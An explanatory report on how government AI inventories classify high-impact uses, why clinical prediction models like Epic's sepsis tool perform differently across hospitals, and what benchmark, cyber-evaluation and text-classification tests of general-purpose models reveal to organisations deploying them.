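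Two offices in the same department can also classify the same tool differently. PATTERN scores the risk that a federal prisoner will reoffend. Justice listed it twice in 2024 and called it rights-impacting both times. In 2025 the Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. The label applies to a use of AI and not to the software, so both offices could be right if one studies the scores and the other acts on them. But we would then expect the bureau, which holds the prisoners, to be the one that applied the label. Veterans Affairs also classified two ultrasound systems, Vivid iq and Vivid E80/E90/E95, differently without explaining why, although their reported output was the same.

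An agency can also avoid the nine questions by changing a system's stage of use. When the Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory in July 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its answers on safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) noted that those answers had all read "in-progress", so deleting them removed little information. Customs and Border Protection removed more when it downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased risk answers it had already completed. The same update raised an airport screening tool to high-impact and added details of its safeguards.

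According to GAO, Homeland Security's guidance makes one official responsible for consulting the people who know each system and checking that submissions are complete and accurate. Despite this procedure, the department's bureaus evidently did not explain their changes consistently.

### Deciding what counts as a principal basis

Much of the disagreement concerns the words "principal basis". Homeland Security put ELITE, a Palantir tool for generating leads, in the middle category because it produces only address data, FedScoop reported. That data can still affect whom officers look for, even though an address is not itself a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be easier to determine whether a system is part of a decision-making process at all. Agencies could probably apply that test more consistently,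 though it would cover many minor uses.

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, an August 2026 memo from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), Kupor (2026) advised agencies that résumé screening, although presumed high-impact, generally isn't if the AI only summarises an application and an official reads the underlying documents and decides from them. He applied similar reasoning to scoring and ranking candidates, provided an official can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's own answers. OPM's blog post about the memo, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, called agencies' reading of the standard "overly cautious".

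Kupor calls his test "functional, not formal". If officials merely approve what the AI produces, the use is high-impact regardless of the formal procedure. An agency must also document the facts that justify an exemption. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clear instructions. But he told Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, that an AI summary or recommendation could strongly influence who gets a job without being subject to the required safeguards.

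His objection is sound, and the exemption is also circular. An agency gets it because its officials review applications independently, but an exempt agency doesn't have to answer the inventory's questions about operator training and monitoring, which would provide some evidence of whether they do. The memo does call for sampling and quality checks, which would help if agencies published the results. Its optional model wording for the exemption includes a promise to revisit the decision if tests or audits show that the review isn't working, and a space for the facts of the particular workflow. That space is an improvement on Justice's stock sentence, provided agencies don't copy one another's descriptions.

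### Fewer blanks, with gains and losses in a few agencies

Supporters of a common form can fairly reply that agencies left fewer blanks. Between 2024 and 2025, entries with no answer about who developed the system fell from about one in five to under 3%, and blanks on demographic variables fell from 57.6% to 34.5%. The share of entries that named an AI technique rose from 44.4% in 2023, when agencies described their techniques in their own words, to 99.3% in 2025, when they chose from a fixed list. This is an improvement on the inventories GAO examined for 2022.

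But the improvement was far from general. The next table covers three questions that agencies had to answer about the matched uses in both years. A gain is a blank in 2024 that became an answer in 2025, and a loss is the reverse.

| Question | Uses compared | Gains | Gains from Justice | Losses | Losses from Veterans Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data does the system use? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
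| Does it involve personal information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Does it have security authorisation? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

The Justice Department left whole columns blank in 2024 and filled them in the next year, while Veterans Affairs did nearly the opposite. In 2024, Veterans Affairs listed the data used in its Care Assessment Needs Score, a health-risk score, including laboratory results, medical conditions and race or ethnicity. In 2025 it left the same questions blank, with no sign that the system had changed. Someone who read only the totals could mistake a change in how one department answers the questions for a trend across the government.

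More answers did not always provide more information. Only 36 entries named a demographic variable in 2025, down from 65, because many agencies gave a general assurance of legal compliance instead. The fixed list of techniques also loses detail, since "classical machine learning" is less informative to an expert than "regression" was. Yes-or-no answers can also depend on how an official interprets the question. The Interior Department said in 2024 that about three-quarters of its uses had security authorisation, and in 2025 that 88.4% did not. The authorisation may belong to a larger system that contains the AI, so an official could defend either answer.

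Agencies gave the least information on the risk questions. They reported established operator training for 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses. Justice reported training in progress for all of its uses, and Veterans Affairs left every answer blank. Timing partly explains the low figure. After the April deadline, Veterans Affairs answered all nine questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and took four others out of deployment, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Without the Veterans Affairs entries, the share with established training rises to about 31%, which is still low.

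The common form has therefore worked best for facts that an official can look up and choose from a list. It has done much less to make agencies agree on judgements, such as whether a system has a significant effect on someone's rights.

OMB has also moved some of the most common uses of AI out of the main form. It considers it impracticable to list every use of ordinary commercial software separately, so an agency can report 20 common tasks, such as summarising a long report or drafting a document, once for the whole organisation. In this separate file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. The file has no questions about what data staff give it or who checks the results, so the same entry could cover summarising a trade magazine and summarising a disabled person's benefit claim.

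High-impact uses of such software still need their own entries. The main inventory contains some for Copilot, and GovExec counted 102 uses that run on a version of it. Whether a use gets an entry depends on somebody noticing that an everyday tool is now being used for a serious task. The Energy Department listed two Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact, then changed both to not high-impact in April 2026.

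Das and colleagues recommend permanent public identifiers, a stated reason for every reclassification, and labels that distinguish a late answer from one the rules no longer require. Identifiers should be the easiest to provide, because OMB already asks agencies to number their uses and forbids them to reuse a number, though it lets them delete the numbers before publication. Explaining reclassifications would take more work, but only a small part of the inventory would need it.

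### New York City's list of its own tools

New York City has a smaller version of the same problem. A local law requires its agencies to report certain algorithmic tools each year. In 2023, the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audited the city's management of AI in a sample of agencies, including the police and the child welfare service, and found that their approaches varied. His follow-up of August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out all three of his original recommendations. The city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reported that auditors also found that agencies were not reporting their uses clearly and had not agreed on what counts as AI.

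The city replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. This is compatible with the audit, because a list can grow every year and still omit most of what agencies use. A city that depends on self-reporting has no independent total to compare the list with. New York State has the same problem. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies had publicly reported AI that could directly affect the public. The number of agencies using such AI may well be small, but the inventory alone cannot confirm that.

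In 2025, before the follow-up audit, the city council ordered the creation of an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, assess their risks and handle public complaints. The office was due by June 2026, and the city has budgeted for six posts. With so few staff, it could start by comparing a few agencies' lists with their software contracts.

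## Whether a model's measured accuracy holds at a new site

In the US inventory, agencies report whether they tested a high-impact system before deploying it. A test on another organisation's cases is weak evidence of how accurate the system will be at the agency, because a model's accuracy can differ between sites.

Hospitals provide the best measurements of this change because hundreds of them run the same products and their records show what later happened to each patient. One of the most closely studied products predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released one version in 2018 and another in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 organisations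 with 731 hospitals were using the 2022 version, and more than 100 organisations still used the 2018 version. The software gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

### Measures of accuracy

Studies of these tools use five main measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags. If 100 patients have sepsis and 60 of them trigger an alert, sensitivity is 60%.
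- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. If a nurse answers ten alerts and finds two cases, the PPV is 20%.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for a coin toss. Some papers call it the c-statistic.
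- Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual results. If a model gives each of 200 patients a 10% risk, about 20 of them should fall ill.

Lowering the alert threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, because the model then flags more patients both with and without the condition. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing studies. But a hospital must choose a threshold to run an alert, so AUROC alone is of little use for predicting what its staff will experience.

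A model can also go on ranking patients correctly while its predicted risks become badly wrong. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, its average predicted risk was 5.6%, but 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout. *Validation of prediction models*, a study of hospital patients with heart failure, found that risk factors had much the same effect at every centre, but the underlying level of risk varied substantially.

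### One model in four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested the second Epic model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems, using the same definition of sepsis throughout. At each site they found the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%, then compared the other measures at that threshold.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Median warning |
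|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 4.2 hours |

At these thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three sites. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss more than 40% of its cases. A high AUROC did not guarantee a useful warning, since Emory had the second-highest AUROC and the shortest warning time.

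All four sites had already fine-tuned the model, adjusting it with data from their own past patients, so the differences in the table remained even after the step meant to fit the model to each hospital. Fine-tuning may still have helped. When the researchers ran the first version on the same patients, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, a wider and lower range than the second version's. But the second version also uses a different kind of model, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from local tuning.

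The results also leave out some patients with sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit unless a complete blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Michigan's 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining cases, so the model gave usable early warning for no more than about 42% of all sepsis patients there. That figure depends partly on how quickly the hospital can draw and analyse blood.

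### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alert

PPV depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top line is the share of all patients who have sepsis and trigger an alert. The bottom line adds those who trigger an alert without having sepsis. With Michigan's figures, the calculation is:

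(0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 ≈ 13%

Out of 1,000 patients, about 25 alerts are correct and 163 are false.

If the same model is used at a hospital where only 1.8% of patients have sepsis, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its PPV falls to about 6%. Out of 1,000 patients, about 11 alerts are correct and 167 are false. The model still distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it as well as before, but each alert is less than half as likely to be correct.

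MetroHealth has that 1.8% prevalence, yet its PPV was 20%. Its specificity was 0.96, so the model raised false alarms for 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan. A hospital therefore can't predict its PPV by combining its own prevalence with another hospital's sensitivity and specificity.

Sensitivity and specificity can differ greatly between groups of patients, even at the same threshold. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests of an Epic model that predicts death within a year. At a threshold of 45, sensitivity was 63% and specificity 70% among patients with advanced cancer, compared with 23% and 98% among people aged 65 or over in general.

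### The first model and the meaning of I²

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first sepsis model, based on three sites. Patel and colleagues combined 11 results from three outside studies, all below 0.76, and got an average of 0.65. Nine of the results came from one hospital network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies in the review concerned first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each site. The point about the older model is fair, but Wong and colleagues found large differences between sites after adaptation. The spokesperson also said that the review's main conclusion, that such tools benefit from local validation, matches Epic's guidance to customers.

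Patel and colleagues report an I² of 99.7% for the 11 results. I² is the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences between sites and not from chance. In simplified form:

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the sites' true results, and s is the typical sampling error in one site's result. A value of 99.7% means that sampling error explains almost none of the variation between sites, so chance in which patients were tested does not fully explain the AUROC of 0.54 at one hospital.

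I² can be high even when results are close together, and an I² of 99.7% does not mean that the model fails at 99.7% of hospitals. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die, has an I² of 97.2%, yet 14 of its 15 results lie between 0.72 and 0.85 and their average almost matches Epic's own figure. I² is high partly because the studies are large. *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2008) showed with simulations that I² climbs towards 100% as studies grow, even when the true differences between them stay the same.

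The sepsis results have a standard deviation of about 0.06. With a sampling error of 0.005, which is realistic for hospitals with tens of thousands of patients, the formula gives an I² of about 99%. If each study had only a few dozen sepsis cases and a sampling error of 0.05, the same real differences would give an I² of 59%.

A hospital choosing a tool needs to know what result it might get. The tutorial *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* recommends a prediction interval for this, which estimates the range where the true result at a new site is likely to fall. Patel and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, but that describes the average across sites. Treating the 11 results as a random sample gives a prediction interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.80, which ranges from useless to fairly good. This interval is a rough guide because nine of the 11 results come from one network.

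### Why accuracy changes

I² does not identify the cause of the differences. Wong and colleagues kept the definition of sepsis and the counting method the same, so the differences they found must come from the patients, the records, the hospitals' routines or the local tuning. Other researchers kept the hospital the same and changed one feature of the test, which comes closer to isolating a cause.

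Measured accuracy depends heavily on case mix, the range of patients a hospital treats. A model can pick out one very ill person more easily among mostly healthy people than among other very ill people. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system that had trained the model on its own patients. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

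The same pattern helps explain the differences between hospitals. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in the nine-hospital network, the first model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of encounters, had the lowest AUROCs. But the sepsis rate alone is a poor predictor of the model's performance, since the model did better at a hospital with a rate of 8.2% than at one with 6.5%.

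Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that estimated the size of this effect for 104 models of heart disease. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 on the original data to 0.64 on new patients. About a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more similar to one another than the original patients were.

A model's measured accuracy can change with the definition of the outcome, even when the patients and the model stay the same. Dutta and colleagues scored the same 198,494 encounters against three standard definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is common in research, SEP-1 is the basis of hospital quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event is a public health definition. They calculated positive predictive value (PPV) at thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms.

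| Definition | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The health system could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94, depending on how it defines sepsis. The SEP-1 definition gives the highest AUROC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many patients meet it.

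The dispute over the first Epic model involved a similar disagreement. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. Researchers at Michigan used clinical criteria closer to those of the federal government, excluded scores recorded after clinicians had intervened, and got an AUROC of 0.63. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) reports that the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said, without accusing Epic of a miscalculation, that the two sides differed over when sepsis begins and that billing codes are too imprecise to be clinically useful.

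Hospitals also record data in different ways. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other personal characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on scanner type and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52. The model had apparently relied on signs of how the hospital handled suspected fractures, and another hospital may handle them differently. A model trained on carelessly kept records can even become less accurate when records are kept more carefully.

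Care routines affect a model in much the same way. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and the order becomes part of the record the model uses. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a test of the first Epic model on 77,000 patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the test used scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when it used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when it used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. A hospital where doctors order cultures early could therefore measure high accuracy for a model that gives them no new information.

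The second version seems less dependent on doctors' suspicions. Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (another common check for sepsis). Dutta and colleagues also found that the AUROC barely fell when they excluded scores after the order for cultures or antibiotics. However, their AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores after the first lactate order, so the model may still depend on doctors' suspicions at some sites.

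Once a model is in use, it can change the clinical routines that researchers rely on to measure its accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, and so make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues could not rule this out, although sepsis rates at their four sites stayed close to past levels. An alert can also look like a false alarm because staff responded to it and prevented the illness.

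### Local validation and small samples

These results give hospitals a strong reason to validate models locally. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to begin by running a model silently, so that it scores real patients but staff don't see the scores. This tests the model on the hospital's own patients, records and routines, without its alerts influencing the doctors. Mass General Brigham ran the sepsis model silently for five and a half months before deciding whether to use it.

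A single test can also mislead. De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, studied a model that predicts recovery from a type of bleeding around the brain. They had data from 14 sources, and for each source they built the model on the other 13 and tested it on the one left out. The average AUROC was 0.74, but single results ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. Someone who saw only one result could have concluded that the model was worthless or excellent.

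Small samples were part of the problem. One source had 60 patients and an AUROC of 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.91. But the model probably did perform badly in the trial with the worst result, which had 327 patients and an interval of 0.45 to 0.59, well below the average.

De Winkel and colleagues mainly warn against drawing general conclusions about a model from one study. A hospital that tests a model on its own patients has a narrower purpose. Its own data suit that purpose, but getting enough of them is difficult. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the less common outcome. At Michigan's sepsis rate of 4.1%, 100 cases means about 2,400 patients, and at MetroHealth's 1.8% it means about 5,600. Even with 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 70%.

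Large hospitals see that many patients within weeks, but small ones take longer. The two smallest hospitals in Mass General Brigham together had 102 sepsis cases during the silent test under the Sepsis-3 definition, and only 19 under SEP-1. Either hospital alone might need a year to collect the minimum. A small hospital would do better to start with results from similar hospitals, pool its data with theirs and use its own figures to look for large discrepancies. It also has to keep checking the model's accuracy after launch, whoever pays for the work, because patients and treatments change.

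### Which parts of the test carry over

A hospital can copy most of a test's design. The core parts are the definition of the outcome, the protocol for collecting and counting scores, and the list of measures to report. If these stay the same, a difference between two hospitals' results is evidence of a difference between the hospitals themselves. Copying the design is easier for sepsis models than for general-purpose models, which have no single outcome to define.

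The definition of sepsis has to be exact. Wong and colleagues say they used Sepsis-3, as do Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. But Wong and colleagues identified organ damage with a detailed score called SOFA, while Tuttle and colleagues used a shorter version of it. Two hospitals that want to compare results should share the code that labels the patients as well as the name of the definition.

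Tuttle and colleagues also showed that measured accuracy depends heavily on the counting method. They tested a version of the second Epic model without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. For each patient with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. When they instead went through each stay hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed the score within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

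Counting by patient shows whether the model ever flags the people who become ill, while counting by prediction is closer to what a nurse sees when an alert appears. A supplier that reports only the per-patient figure makes the tool look much less disruptive than it is. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, as hospitals often do to spare their staff, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alerts blocked later correct ones.

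Each hospital has to work out its own alert threshold, PPV and number of alerts. At Tufts, the health system in Tuttle and colleagues' study, Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for the first evaluation, which gave a sensitivity of 62%. In Wong and colleagues' study, the same threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites. The right threshold also depends on who answers the alerts. In a 2021 statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses.

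Michigan and MetroHealth each had about 270 encounters a day during the study. At thresholds that gave both hospitals 60% sensitivity, the results work out to about 50 flagged patients a day at Michigan and about 14 at MetroHealth. A team large enough to check every flagged patient at MetroHealth could be overwhelmed at Michigan.

Measured accuracy is also not enough to tell whether patients benefit. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports on a tool for children in two emergency departments, where an alert prompted staff to meet and discuss the child. The model was less accurate than its supplier had reported, but children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner after it was introduced. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, which could have been chance. The study compared the periods before and after the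 tool was introduced, so other changes in care may explain the faster treatment. If the alerts did help, the benefit depended on staff who had time to meet and knew what to do next.

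## What tests of general-purpose models tell the organisations that use them

A hospital can test a sepsis model by running it on past patients and counting the errors, because the model has only one use. A general-purpose language model has thousands of possible uses. One department may use it to sort letters while another uses it to write software, and its score on one task may be a poor guide to its performance on the other.

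The model is only part of the system an organisation deploys, which also includes the prompt (the model's written instructions), the records it can read, the tools it can operate and the staff who act on its output. Two councils that buy the same model can therefore end up with systems that make different mistakes. This setup matters even more for an agent, a system that takes a series of actions by itself, because missing one file early on can spoil every later step.

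### What a model can do and how reliably a system does it

A capability claim is a claim that a model can do something at all, such as find a way into a well-protected network. A reliability claim is about how often a particular system does a particular job correctly, such as a claim that a council's assistant sends 95% of complaints to the right team.

Claims about what a model can do tend to carry over between organisations. A single well-documented success shows that the model can do the task, and another organisation can expect the same ability if it recreates the conditions. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, because a better prompt or another tool might have led to success. Claims about reliability tend not to carry over, because they are averages over a set of cases and change with the cases as well as the setup, just as the accuracy of sepsis models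 changed between hospitals.

A very capable model can still be frustrating to use. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that most of the feedback he had seen was negative. These are impressions, not measurements, but few benchmark scores would show a buyer this kind of problem.

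### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. Its maker, the ARC Prize foundation, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve every game. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, but only with a special setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz.

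The two setups differ in their harness, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what information it keeps between requests. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

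ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison for the previous model, which OpenAI released in September. Each run cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. The adapted harness was cheaper at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
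| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The effort setting hardly affected the score with the adapted harness, but with the standard harness the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort settings. Even a simple finding like "the effort setting doesn't matter" can therefore be true in one setup and badly wrong in another.

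The Next Web's headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is too strong. The harness can't solve a game without the model, so the 99.9% score reflects both. ARC Prize treats the scores as separate measures of how models compare on equal terms and how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it.

The argument had begun in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use a common setup for ranking models, but 7.8% was not the limit of the model's ability.

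ARC Prize now reports scores for both the standard and the adapted harness on its leaderboard, but a summary table of results from ARC Prize has a single ARC-AGI-3 column with no harness specified. The table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, which matches the standard harness, and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, which matches the adapted one. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still remarkable but a much smaller rise than the table suggests.

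An organisation that uses Astra runs it in its own harness, which a software supplier may have written for an older model. If that harness discards the model's reasoning between steps, Astra may perform much worse than the best published score implies. Neither score predicts how well Astra will process invoices, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

### A cyber test with the safeguards off

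The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had no human help, and the network had no planted way in. The test conditions determine what a company can conclude from this result.

The AI Security Institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance where safeguards are working, as in public deployment. A security manager can infer that an attacker with a similar model and no safeguards would be dangerous, but not that any OpenAI customer could get the same results.

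Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) tested the model on a network that no security team was watching, so the test can't show whether defenders would have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. A setup error also gave the model a head start, and it might have succeeded less often without that advantage.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. This shows that it can break into this network under these conditions, but 12 runs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. If the true rate were 78%, 12 successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). All 12 runs also used the same network, so they don't show how success varies between companies.

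### Eight ways to sort the same questions

Sorting text into categories is a much more ordinary use of AI. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,200 questions that MPs had asked British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008. The model had to assign each question to one of 21 policy topics. Yorke could then compare its labels with those that human coders had already assigned for a research project.

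The experiment compared eight configurations of the same model. The default prompt contained descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six worked examples. Other versions left out the examples, included an instruction to reason step by step, named the historical period or allowed free-text answers. An official setting up such a tool could reasonably choose any of these.

The eight configurations agreed with the human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of questions, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. But the configurations disagreed with each other on 24.3% of the questions. In 2006, for example, an MP asked for help for women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge in financial crisis. Five configurations filed the question under law and crime, as the human coders had, and three filed it under social welfare.

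Some of this variation occurs even when nobody changes the setup. Yorke ran the default configuration five times, and pairs of runs differed on an average of 2.78% of labels. Each alternative configuration differed from the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels.

The overall mix of topics changed less. The same five topics were the most common in every configuration, although the top two, government operations and international affairs, swapped places in three of them. Any configuration would therefore be reliable enough for a minister who wanted to know roughly what MPs ask about, but not for an official who had to deal with individual questions.

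Agreement between configurations was a poor check on correctness. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label but the human coders had given a different one. The humans may have been wrong about some of these, but the eight configurations used the same model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all the configurations agreed, the default's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no labels changed. A supplier could raise its reported accuracy in the same way by dropping "ambiguous" cases from its test.

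The configurations differed most in which cases would reach a human reviewer. UK government guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained staff. Yorke simulated a simple version, in which a reviewer checks any label scoring below 0.99. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at a chosen point in its output. The table compares two of the configurations, and its last row is an estimate from the other figures.

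| | Default | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human coders, all questions | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Share sent to a reviewer | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Agreement with human coders, questions not sent | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Disputed labels that nobody would review | about 126 | about 372 |

With the default prompt, reviewers would see about 430 of the 1,200 questions, including roughly two-thirds of those where the model and the coders disagreed. With the step-by-step reasoning prompt, they would see about 11 questions and miss nearly all the disagreements, even though the review rule and threshold are the same. A second agency that copied the rule and threshold but used the step-by-step prompt would therefore review almost no questions.

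The result may have a technical cause. When the model reasons before answering, the program may have read the score at a point before the final answer, so the score may not measure confidence in that answer. Yorke says the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident in general. An agency could easily make the same mistake in its own software, and would notice only if it checked what the scores measured.

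The experiment covers one task and one model, so the 24.3% is not an estimate for other uses. Yorke started with 17 configurations, but labels and scores survived for only eight after a cloud environment was deleted. The repeat runs took place five months after the main experiment, using a model name that did not specify the exact version, so changes to the model could explain part of the gap between repeats and configurations. The experiment also did not involve real reviewers.

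Yorke also read 37 UK and EU documents on how public bodies should check AI. Both sets call for testing and human oversight, but they leave much of the choice of measures and pass marks to the organisations. One UK framework suggests, as an example, that reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The British register's template lets departments leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products, so an official in another department who wants to borrow such a tool may not be able to tell from the record which model the test results describe.

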